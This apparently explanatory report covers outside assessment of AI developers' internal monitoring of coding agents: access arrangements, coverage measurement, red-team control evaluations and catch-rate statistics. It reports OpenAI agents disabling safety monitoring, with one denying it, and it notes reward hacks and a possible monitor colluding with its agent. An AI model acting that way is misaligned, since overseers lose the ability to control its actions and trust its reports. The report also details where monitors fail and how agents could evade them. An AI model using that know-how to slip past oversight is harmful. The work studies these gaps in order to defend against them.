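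Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would give no assurance. They also think voluntary schemes are unfair in that only the companies that cooperate face the risk.

An assessment also takes staff time, because engineers have to explain systems, lawyers have to review documents, and someone has to escort visitors. Standard contracts and a single liaison officer reduce the work, and much of the setup resembles what a company does for any new employee. The developer may also be able to reuse the results in reports required by law. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

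These protections become a problem if the developer can cite them to refuse any inconvenient request. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors receive the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that the developer grant further requests unless it can give a specific reason not to. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without adequate justification. At a minimum, the assessor should record its requests and the developer's refusals, and say which claims it could not test as a result.

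### The September pledges

In September 2026, the heads of two developers promised roughly this kind of access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in an essay to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

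On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it can't veto publication of METR's conclusions.

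Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work that includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Many details were still unsettled at the time of the announcement.

Ongoing access gives METR the kind of long engagement that Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-3. That level also requires authority to examine any system, process or decision, which an internal risk team's permissions might not include. Access is not enough, because the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests also matter, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out.

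### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI described what it wanted from assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the areas for assessment included how agents interact with access controls, sandboxes and detection under realistic conditions. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research and METR were already familiar with OpenAI's systems. The others were Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire, a company that analyses their internal workings.

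The table combines the assessors' announcements, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with the OpenAI terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Team | Duration | Access | Exclusions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control measures, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it | Six people | Four months | In the first stage, selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers | No substantive talks with employees outside an approved list unless OpenAI is told first |
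| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); a second assessment, of monitors, has preliminary agreement | — | — | Samples of checkpoints, training and evaluation records, and monitoring records from that run | First phase covers only the selected run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception | Staff approved by OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected evaluations; many past transcripts; safety documents | OpenAI decides on any further access |
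| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Interpretability researchers | — | Models' internal workings, analysed on Goodfire's platform | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's staff can study an internal-only model but can't publish results about it. Much of the work in the table concerns how models behave and how training shapes them. Apollo Research's work on detection and METR's planned assessment of monitors are the most closely related to the controls on internal agents. None of the four focuses mainly on sandboxes, agents' permissions or the protection of model weights, even though OpenAI had asked for tests of access controls and sandboxing in its September document.

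### Does this count as employee-like access?

Critics say OpenAI's program falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx values these interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

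Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, under which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. In September, Apollo Research had argued that meaningful external testing requires "employee-equivalent access", which its own pilot does not provide.

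OpenAI says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. Its spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request a formal statement from OpenAI about something they learned informally.

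The critics are right about the pledge, since an employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without telling management first. But the pilots go further than OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that, by default, assessors received models intended for release, with deeper access where an evaluation needed it. Sample contract clauses published with it treated the terms of the agreement as confidential, whereas Apollo Research and Transluce can now describe the conditions they work under.

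The restrictions matter more for some claims than for others. METR can probably learn a lot about one training run without reading Slack. Apollo Research is examining whether any model has ever attempted subversion during internal use. Establishing that none has is much harder, because counterevidence could be anywhere in the company, including in the memory of an engineer who saw something odd but isn't on the approved list.

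OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access. They have not yet settled the details.

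## Checking how much agent activity is monitored

Once assessors have access, they should measure coverage before they test how good the monitor is. Even a monitor with an excellent catch rate can't flag transcripts it never processes. Coverage is also easier to check, because measuring it is mostly counting, while testing a catch rate means writing harmful transcripts and arguing over whether they are realistic.

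The assessor calculates coverage by dividing the agent activity the monitor read in a given period by all agent activity in that period. The activity the monitor read is usually easy to count, since the monitoring system can log what it reads. Total activity is harder to count, because that system has no record of agents that nobody connected to it.

### What goes into the percentage

A developer might truthfully report that it monitors 99% of activity in its main coding tool, 85% of all traffic from its strongest models, or 50% of everything its agents do, including in training runs and evaluations. A reader who sees only "99%" can't tell how much activity the developer left out of the calculation.

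Training and evaluations are serious omissions because a model in training or under evaluation may use tools and run code much as it does in ordinary internal work. Its actions can also have real effects, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

The share of activity monitored also depends on whether sessions or actions are counted. Suppose agents complete 900 short sessions of 10 actions each and 100 long sessions of 500 actions each. A monitor that reads all the short sessions and half of the long ones has read 95% of sessions but only 58% of actions. Agents also have the most room to do something elaborate in long sessions, so a count of sessions alone could be badly misleading.

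Charnock and colleagues explain that developers often apply a cheaper, weaker monitor broadly and keep the most capable one for riskier activity, because running the most capable one on everything is very expensive. The rules that decide which monitor checks which activity can send dangerous work to the weaker one by mistake, so the assessor should report coverage separately for each monitor.

Finally, a developer may count activity as covered because its system is set up to send that activity to a monitor, though some of it may never arrive. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose a coverage claim that monitors run in all internal deployment contexts. This could be true even if a developer's monitor skips a tenth of what agents do in every context. Only activity the monitor actually read counts toward a claim about detection.

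### How to measure it

The assessor starts by listing every place where agents run. Engineers can name the main ones, such as the standard coding tool, training runs and evaluations. To find the rest, the assessor can search the company's code for calls to models, check which teams hold credentials for them, and look at who is using the computing power. For each place, the assessor should record which models run there, what they can access, roughly how much they do, and which monitor reads the results.

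The list needs to be detailed. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring in METR's March 2026 pilot at Anthropic did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, or any calls to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. A list that gave Claude Code only one entry would have shown that the outside traffic was unmonitored, but not that the subagent calls were.

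Next, the assessor compares the monitor's records with records from other systems. The servers that run the models can log each session, and storage and network systems can log what an agent opened or sent. Suppose the servers recorded 10,000 sessions last week and the monitor read 9,400. The developer might explain that 350 of the missing sessions were exempt and that 50 failed because of errors. That leaves 200 unexplained sessions, which the assessor should look at first.

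The comparison is useful only if an agent could not have altered both sets of records. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that developers should treat agents' transcripts as untrusted input and the systems that record them as security-critical. Rein also thinks current models are still relatively bad at hiding what they have done, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs. Independent records should therefore reveal a lot for now, if the developer keeps them. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power.

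Matching records shows that a session is missing but not always why. To find out, the assessor can give agents harmless tasks, each containing a unique phrase, and search for the phrase at every stage between the agent and the monitor. Some of the tasks should start subagents, run for hours or crash partway through. Crashes can destroy records. In the Hugging Face case, resets and early terminations left an estimated 10% of agent activity missing from the transcripts.

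Traced tasks are good for finding faults but poor for estimating how common those faults are, because the assessor deliberately chose awkward ones. To estimate that, the assessor needs a random sample of real sessions. If the monitor read every one of *n* randomly chosen sessions, the assessor can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3 in *n* sessions overall. For a sample of 60, that limit is about 5%. To lower it to 0.1%, the assessor would need a sample of about 3,000 with no missed sessions, which is practical only if software does the matching.

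Finally, the assessor needs to test the reason for each exemption from monitoring. Some exemptions are sensible, since monitoring costs money and some tools can do little damage, but the reasons can be wrong. At OpenAI, METR identified two unmonitored agent tools that were supposedly read-only. METR thought an agent could exploit both, but did not confirm this.

### The exercise at OpenAI

METR made that finding during a three-week exercise with Redwood Research at OpenAI in July and August 2026, the most detailed outside check of coverage so far. Rein and Kaufman describe the exercise as a pilot in giving outsiders a high level of access. Its main product was a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The exercise was separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, although the incident became public on the day the exercise began.

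The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, and the monitor's prompts and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Constantin (2026), in *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI’s agents could slip past its monitor*, adds that the two had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. This access was good for finding out how the monitoring system works, but less good for measuring what had passed through it, because OpenAI had not logged some of the data they needed.

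Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports METR's estimate that 75% to 94% of agent traffic through OpenAI's Responses API was eligible for monitoring, with "substantial uncertainty in both directions". This estimate, METR's broadest, includes only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. For the part of this traffic that came from internal agents using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the figure was 99.2%.

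"Eligible" traffic is traffic that OpenAI intended to reach a monitor. Bugs, errors or load shedding (dropping requests when a system is too busy) could still stop some of it. Errors seem to have been a minor problem, since the information METR saw suggested the monitor failed on fewer than 0.2% of requests. With a few minor exceptions, the monitor also received everything the agent had seen.

The monitor missed much more traffic because it skipped one kind of event, in which an agent condenses its memory to make room for more work. METR estimated that this left roughly 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. If the eligible share was 99.2% throughout, the monitor covered only about 89% of Codex traffic in those months. The 10% figure is uncertain because the missing logs affected this estimate. OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem before the outside assessors arrived,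 and they fixed it during the exercise.

The percentages also leave out two large areas: OpenAI's internal research inference service, which is a separate system for running models, and reinforcement learning. METR could not estimate the size of the inference service. The monitor did not cover any reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, though OpenAI told METR that it had monitored some training activity between March and June.

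All this describes the system up to 21 July. On 18 August, a week after the exercise ended, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced wider monitoring of models' reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report that the company's monitoring requirements now extend to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Coverage is therefore probably better than it was in July, but the requirements don't show how much activity is actually monitored, and METR has not assessed the expanded system. METR also has not checked OpenAI's statement that it has patched the production flaws the exercise found, which included ways for agents to evade the monitor.

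### Why OpenAI's own figure was so different

In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic was not covered by its monitor, and that most of this traffic came from bespoke or local set-ups. METR measured something different, so its estimates, which look far worse, are not directly comparable.

| Figure | Share of what | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% (OpenAI) | Internal coding-agent traffic | Traffic outside the monitor's coverage | March 2026 |
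| 75% to 94% (METR) | Agent traffic through the Responses API from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | Traffic OpenAI intended to monitor | Up to 21 July 2026 |
| 99.2% (METR) | The part of that traffic from internal Codex agents | Traffic OpenAI intended to monitor | Up to 21 July 2026 |
| About 10% (METR) | Internal Codex traffic that OpenAI intended to monitor | Traffic the monitor did not read because it skipped one kind of event | May to July 2026 |

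The fairest comparison is between OpenAI's figure and METR's 99.2%, since both concern coding agents. METR estimated that 0.8% of Codex traffic was not eligible, at least eight times the share OpenAI gave. The gap is still small, and four months of new tools and changing traffic could explain it. The range of 75% to 94% doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, because it includes agents that do other kinds of work.

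METR's 10% estimate is harder to reconcile with the impression that OpenAI's statement gave. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's March figure through the summer would have thought that about 0.1% of coding traffic was unmonitored, when the true share was probably closer to 10%. METR's estimate starts in May, so it doesn't show that the March figure was wrong, but it does show that a monitor can miss a large amount of traffic that a developer would naturally describe as covered.

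### Adding up the parts

A total can look very different from the figure for the best-covered tool. Suppose that a coding tool accounts for 60% of a developer's agent activity, with 99.2% coverage, and that the monitor reads 70% of everything else. Total coverage is then:

0.60 × 99.2% + 0.40 × 70% = 59.5% + 28.0% = 87.5%

Of the 12.5% of agent activity that the monitor doesn't read, about 12 percentage points come from outside the coding tool. Perfect coverage of the tool would raise total coverage by only about half a percentage point, so the developer should focus on activity outside the tool.

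The same calculation can be reversed to estimate how much traffic outside Codex was eligible for monitoring. METR has not said what share of the traffic it measured came from Codex. If the share was 60%, and 75% to 94% of all traffic was eligible, then between 39% and 86% of the other traffic must have been eligible. At the low end of that range, most agent work outside Codex would have had no monitor, while at the high end the gap would be modest. The 99.2% figure for Codex can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth.

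An area of unknown coverage widens the range further. Suppose the 87.5% applies to four-fifths of a developer's agent activity, and the remaining fifth runs on a service the assessor couldn't examine. Total coverage is then 70% if the monitor reads nothing on that service and 90% if it reads everything. The assessor should publish that range. Reporting 87.5% and mentioning the service in a footnote would encourage readers to assume that coverage there is about the same.

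### Why the unread part may be the riskiest

A monitor with 87.5% coverage would read 87.5% of harmful attempts only if agents were equally likely to misbehave everywhere, and there are good reasons to expect that they aren't.

Developers tend to monitor standard, widely used tools first, because one connection covers a lot of traffic. The activity left unmonitored is more likely to be experimental, such as a researcher's own set-up or a new kind of training run. Models may also be less well tested there, and other controls may be missing. If four-fifths of harmful attempts in the example happened outside the coding tool, the monitor would read only about 76% of them, even if nobody was trying to avoid it.

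An agent might also cause the gap. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that OpenAI agents disabled safety monitoring during routine coding tasks, and that one of them denied having done so. Nobody yet knows why. They may not have had anything to hide, since an agent fixated on finishing a task may remove whatever seems to be in its way. But some activity then goes unread because of what the agent did, and that activity is far from a random sample. An agent that knew where the monitor didn't run could deliberately misbehave there, even if monitoring covered 99.9% of all activity.

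The assessor should therefore rank gaps by what agents could do in them, as well as by size. A 1% gap in which agents can read model weights or change the monitor's code is more urgent than a 15% gap in which they can only summarise public documents. Charnock and colleagues similarly single out what they call consequential traffic, which includes subagent calls, evaluation runs, and work that touches production systems, training infrastructure or model weights. The standard for this traffic should be complete coverage, with a named person responsible for every exception.

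## Testing whether harmful behaviour would be caught and acted on

Complete coverage means only that a monitor processed every transcript. The assessor still has to stage attempts at harmful behaviour to test whether the monitor would detect them and whether anyone would then act.

### Designing a red-team control evaluation

AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* describes a test of whether a monitor would flag an agent that completed a harmful objective in place of the user's request. Completion matters because many staged attacks fail on their own, and a monitor that flags clumsy failures may still miss the attempts that work. Assessors should therefore calculate the catch rate only from attempts that achieved their objective, or at least report those attempts separately.

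A person, a prompted model or a specially trained model can play the misaligned agent. People invent better attacks, but they work slowly and may not write like an agent. Prompted models quickly produce realistic transcripts, although some refuse the task and others reveal what they are hiding. Anthropic has trained models to undermine the company, and its monitor flagged conversations from all three models tested. But Anthropic had not trained those models to conceal their behaviour, so this was a fairly easy test.

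The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows, so readers need to know which attacker a figure describes. Charnock and colleagues describe a test of the monitoring Anthropic uses during training, which looks for reward hacks (ways for a model to score well without properly doing the task). The monitoring reliably detected around 90% of known hacks. When a model could see the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly revise the detected hacks, around 40% of those tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this second condition unrealistically hard, since a working agent gets no such feedback.

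The assessor should choose which harms to stage based on the claims being tested. Testing a claim about model weights requires staged attempts to copy weights, even if the controls have done well at catching sabotaged code. Each harm should appear in blatant and subtle versions. The test set also needs harmless transcripts that look suspicious, such as an engineer's legitimate request to move a very large file, because a monitor could catch every harm by flagging everything.

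The assessor can protect real work by editing a recorded session instead of running an attack. Anthropic took five real sessions in which the agent had good opportunities for harm and edited them by hand so that it appeared to take them. A live attempt tests more of the system, including logging, but it needs dummy files, credentials that give no access to anything valuable, and someone who can stop it immediately. Afterwards, the developer should keep the transcripts out of training data because later models could learn from them.

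Finally, the assessor has to decide what counts as caught. The monitor may flag an attempt, but a filter may then discard the flag, or a person may read it and see nothing wrong. If the monitor can block actions, the assessor also has to decide whether it should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent executes or publishes it. Apollo Research encountered this question in a test at Anthropic.

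A monitor's detection rate also depends on whether the assessor counts actions or transcripts. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each harmful action, and a transcript contains ten of them. If the chances are independent, the monitor will flag at least one action in about 65% of such transcripts, so both 10% and 65% would be accurate descriptions of its performance.

### Old tests, past incidents and new attacks

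It is easiest to start with the developer's own tests. The assessor can ask for the transcripts, the threshold for a flag and the exact version of the monitor, then rerun the tests and read the cases the monitor missed. This can reveal a scoring mistake, a set of weak attacks, or a published figure that came from a monitor no longer in use. Anthropic's main monitor for agents' actions, for example, ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026 and Opus 4.6 in April. By August it ran on Opus 4.8, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

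A repeated test will still miss whatever the original missed. If engineers improved the monitor by studying its failures on the test transcripts, a high score may show only that they fixed those failures.

Testing a monitor on past incidents shows how it responds to things a real agent did. In April, Anthropic ran its monitor on seven internal transcripts involving reckless behaviour or security risks, and the monitor flagged five. However, a developer can replay only the incidents it knows about, so the results are subject to selection bias. The most informative incidents are those discovered without the monitor's help.

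For example, the earliest of the security incidents Anthropic disclosed occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. The company began its review of test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An assessor could run the April transcript through the monitor as it was then, to see whether it would have caught the incident had it read the transcript, and through the current monitor, to see whether it would catch a repeat.

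New adversarial tests are the best way to find weaknesses that nobody at the developer has thought of. AISI has tested internal monitors at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found weaknesses at both companies, including in every version of the Anthropic monitor it examined. Anthropic used the results to improve successive versions. But it is hard to estimate from a simulated attacker's successes how likely a real agent would be to get past a monitor. AISI lists this as an open question, along with how to make the simulated attacker realistic.

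An assessment can combine these methods. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot on Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether an agent's next action may go ahead. Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions, ran fixed benchmarks and devised new attacks. Anthropic implemented Apollo's recommendations. Apollo plans to repeat these tests when a developer releases a new monitor or when models become riskier. Those seem better triggers than model releases, since developers often change monitors at other times.

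An assessor with limited time should probably cover the old tests and incidents quickly and spend most of the visit trying new attacks. The developer can cover those tests and incidents without help, but it is badly placed to find what its own staff have overlooked.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

METR's exercise at Anthropic, which it made public in March 2026, consisted mostly of new attacks. An Anthropic employee initiated it, and David Rein of METR carried it out. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says Rein was told to imagine being "an evil Claude" and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. *Red-teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems* (METR, 2026) says Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and that staff answered questions throughout.

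Rein therefore knew far more about the controls than an internal agent normally would. This was a good way to find weaknesses quickly, but it did not show whether an agent could find them too. Rein also had models invent and carry out attacks, which helps answer that question.

The weaknesses Rein found could have let a well-informed agent avoid or mislead parts of the monitoring, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. METR thought none of the weaknesses severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic said none was as severe as those it already knew about.

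The models were poor attackers. In one test, they had to tell 16 good ideas for subverting Anthropic's controls from 16 bad ones. The best model got 59% right, little better than guessing, while a researcher who works on monitoring got about 90% on a random sample of 12 ideas. In another test, Opus 4.6 could get past the production monitors only with hints, many attempts and full access to the monitors' instructions.

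This is reassuring about the agents of early March, but it will not remain so for long. Rein wrote that much of the confidence in the system rested on "security by obscurity", and expected that misaligned agents could get away with serious attacks if they could see the whole monitoring system or had trained on its code. More capable models might also work out on their own what these models could not.

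Rein concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but that the chance of catching any particular attack was much lower. For example, if each attempt independently has a 50% chance of being noticed, a developer will notice at least one of five attempts about 97% of the time. But an early attempt that goes unnoticed could make later ones easier. Rein's example was a small rogue deployment that prepares the way for larger sabotage.

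The exercise was short and narrow, and it couldn't produce an overall catch rate because Rein was looking for attacks that would get through, not taking a representative sample. Charnock and colleagues also note that METR's account does not mention any test of what happens after a flag.

Rein worked mostly against a version of the monitor that gave its verdict without first reasoning in writing. Anthropic later switched to one that reasons first. The older version largely stopped 5 of 10 strategies that people had devised with moderate effort, and the newer one scored 7.5 out of 10. This comparison overstates the newer monitor's advantage, because Rein had little chance to adapt the attacks to it.

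METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report, transcripts of covert attacks and the set of 32 ideas. Anthropic was soon using Rein's attacks to test its monitors. Because these attacks will already be among the developer's own tests, a future assessor will need to devise different ones.

### What the published catch rates measure

Suppose a monitor catches 40 of 50 staged attempts. The observed catch rate is 80%, but another 50 attempts of the same kind could easily produce 37 catches or 43. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 67% to 89%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

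Charnock and colleagues say Anthropic reported catch rates above 80%. That is right for most of Anthropic's artificial scenarios, though several samples are small. The table gives some of the results Anthropic published in February and April 2026, with intervals based on the sample sizes.

| Transcripts | Date | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks with simulated tool results | February | 91% of 187 | 86% to 94% |
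| Simple model-written attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | February | 37 of 37 | 91% to 100% |
| Attacks from scholars working with Apollo Research | February | 98% of 46 | 89% to 100% |
| Real sessions edited by hand to include harm | February | 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| Successful hidden tasks in a Linux benchmark | April | 93% of 69 | 84% to 97% |
| Attacks by people in an internal exercise | April | 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
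| Real transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour | April | 5 of 7 | 36% to 92% |

The least realistic transcripts give the most precise results because they are the easiest to produce in large numbers. A model can write 187 artificial attacks in an afternoon, but real incidents are scarce, and people need time to edit real sessions convincingly. With a sample of only seven, the five-out-of-seven result is compatible with a monitor that catches nine in ten such transcripts or one that catches four in ten.

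Some of the April results fell below 80%. A separate monitor, which reads the agent's reasoning and output but not the prompt, flagged 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning. The main monitor's catch rate was 87% on one benchmark, but 63% and 32% on two harder versions of it. Anthropic considers the version with the 32% score less like its real set-up. Against the best strategy from Rein's exercise, the catch rate was about 0%.

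Averaging these figures would not make sense, because the result would depend on how many transcripts of each type Anthropic tested, which is unrelated to how often a misaligned agent would choose each type of attack.

How much a monitor catches also depends heavily on what it can see. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, METR (2026) gave agents an ordinary software or research task and a hidden side task, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. The monitors were told only about the ordinary task and had to judge whether the agent was doing anything else. With GPT-5 as the agent, the average catch rate across monitors was 52% when they could not see the agent's reasoning and 80% when they could.

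These figures include only runs in which the agent completed the side task. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs. The study shows that access to reasoning can help monitors a great deal, but it included too few tasks (six main tasks and nine side tasks) to reliably predict the exact gain elsewhere. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Monitors may have caught that model often enough without its reasoning, or the summaries METR had to use in place of its full reasoning may have left out the useful parts.

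The agents in this study also made little effort to hide their side tasks, and only a small minority of runs showed an interesting strategy for concealment. METR had not trained the agents to do a side task alongside a main one or tried to get the best performance out of them, so the monitors may do worse against a skilled agent than these results suggest. Some of the missed side tasks were almost impossible to spot, because the agent could do the work internally and then write a single number to a file. Including those tasks makes the monitors look worse.

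METR found that stronger agents evaded monitors more often and that stronger monitors caught more. For agents whose reasoning was hidden, the ratio between the agent's and the monitor's abilities helped predict the result. A monitor's catch rate can therefore fall when the developer switches to a stronger agent, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

The benefit of reading an agent's reasoning may also shrink. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra model is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes. An assessor should therefore measure the catch rate with and without the written reasoning. If the rate is high with it and low without it, the control depends on the agent continuing to write down what it is doing.

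### What a clean result can rule out

A monitor can catch every attempt in a test and still have a true miss rate well above zero. If that rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* independent attempts is (1 − *m*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible miss rate is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%. For 50 attempts, that is 5.8%.

The rule of thumb for coverage also applies here. If *n* tests produce no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 in *n*. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the assessor needs about 300 tests with no misses, or nearly 500 with one miss.

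All of this assumes the tests are independent, which they often aren't. On one benchmark, Anthropic ran its monitor three times on each of 20 transcripts and reported a catch rate of 87%. If those were 60 independent tests, the 95% confidence interval would be 76% to 93%. But if the monitor tends to give the same verdict on the same transcript, the effective sample size is closer to 20, and the interval is about 66% to 96%.

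Small variations on one attack cause the same problem. Suppose an assessor devises ten strategies and has a model write 30 transcripts for each. The monitor catches every transcript from nine strategies and none from the tenth. The overall result is 270 out of 300, or 90%, with an apparent interval of 86% to 93%, even though an agent that uses the tenth strategy will evade the monitor every time.

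That example also shows why no number of tests can establish whether harmful behaviour would be caught. A confidence interval accounts for the error from testing only a sample of attempts, but not for kinds of attempt missing from the sample. Similarly, a survey of city residents can be wrong about farmers however large it is. The problem is worse here because an agent trying to avoid detection would look for whatever the testers left out. The wide range of miss rates that the UK AI Security Institute found for a single monitor also came from changing the kind of attack.

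Anthropic responds that Mythos Preview was unlikely to know about the most effective strategies or to use them reliably. Rein's tests of earlier models support this, and the argument was reasonable at the time. But the catch rate then depends on a claim about what the agent knows. The assessor should test that claim separately and retest it for each new model.

A good report would give at least two results for each harm. The first is the catch rate, with an uncertainty interval, for attacks that current agents can produce without help. The second is the best result a well-informed person achieved against the controls in a stated amount of time. If the controls catch 95% of agents' attacks but a person can reliably evade them, the developer has some protection now but may lose it when agents improve or the person's method leaks.

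A monitor could also collude with the agent it monitors. Anthropic ran a small number of scenarios in which a misaligned monitor might want to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of the same model. It saw nothing concerning, but acknowledged that the scenarios were probably not very realistic. AISI says there is so far no way to establish that a monitor can be trusted.

### From a flag to a person

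A flag can prevent harm only if someone acts on it, and most flags are false. If one transcript in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, it will produce about 500 false flags and at most one correct flag per 100,000 transcripts. At the 5% false-positive rate in METR's study, it would produce about 5,000 false flags for each harmful transcript.

Serious cases may be much rarer than that. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a search for models that had reached the open internet. The search found about one case per 120 million transcripts, though it may have missed others. At that frequency, a 0.5% false-positive rate would produce some 600,000 false flags for each real case.

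In February 2026, Anthropic had on the order of 10,000 flags a week, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts along with machine-written summaries. No research team can read that much, so the filters between the monitor and the reader matter almost as much as the monitor. Anthropic had tested the monitor but not the filter.

By April, Anthropic had tried a simple test of one filter by placing the five transcripts from its internal exercise among a day's ordinary traffic. The system passed on four of them. The 95% interval for that rate is 38% to 96%, so the test shows that the filter can work but not how well. Anthropic did not run a similar test for its other monitor, and it regularly updated the filters without checking whether they had begun to discard more real attacks.

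If ten of a million transcripts are harmful, a monitor with an 80% catch rate and a 0.5% false-positive rate flags eight harmful transcripts and about 5,000 harmless ones. If the filters then discard 95% of the false flags and one in five of the real ones, about six harmful and 250 harmless transcripts remain. A reviewer who reads 50 a week needs about five weeks to get through them. Sorting by severity helps only if the software ranks the serious transcripts correctly.

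GovAI argues that developers' current reports leave out the figures needed to judge whether harmful behaviour would be caught and acted on. It recommends that they report what fraction of staged attacks reaches human review, what fraction of those the reviewers escalate, how long detection takes, and the coverage for each type of use. The two fractions mean little if the staged attacks don't resemble real ones, so GovAI also asks developers to stage realistic attacks. An assessor with access to the live system can measure all of these figures directly.

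The reviewers need testing as much as the software. People who see hundreds of false alarms in a row tend to stop looking closely. Anthropic noticed this among employees who approve agents' commands before they run. The approvals appeared to offer weak protection, probably because almost nothing the employees saw was malicious. The researchers who read flagged transcripts are specialists and may do better, but finding out requires planting staged attempts in their queue without telling them which are staged.

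Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an audit of three models that researchers had trained to commit sabotage. An automated auditing agent surfaced only one of them by itself. A person reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts supplied the evidence needed to catch the other two. If the same holds for monitoring, a developer that replaces its last human readers with another model to save money could miss more harmful behaviour than it expects.

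After a reviewer escalates a case, the assessor should check how long staff took to identify the agent, stop it and reverse what it had done, and whether they looked for similar actions elsewhere. Timestamps from past incidents provide some of this information, and an unannounced staged incident can provide the rest.

Anthropic says it is more likely to assign a well-staffed team to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. This is a sensible use of staff time, but subtle sabotage could look just like such a failure. An assessor could test for this by staging one ambiguous case and one blatant one and comparing how staff respond. At Anthropic, people do most of the investigating, partly in person, so an agent would struggle to derail an investigation by tampering with messages.

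Within 24 hours, Anthropic fixed one of the flaws Rein found. This shows that its engineers can move fast when a trusted colleague clearly describes a problem to them. It is weaker evidence of how quickly they would respond to an unexplained flag at the weekend.

The assessor can then multiply the results for the separate stages. If monitors read 90% of harmful transcripts and flag 80% of those they read, and a person recognises 70% of the flagged ones in time, the developer catches 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 50%, of attempts in time to act. Flagging every harmful transcript the monitors read would raise this only to 63%. Raising timely recognition to 95% instead would bring it to 68%, and might require only a weekend rota.

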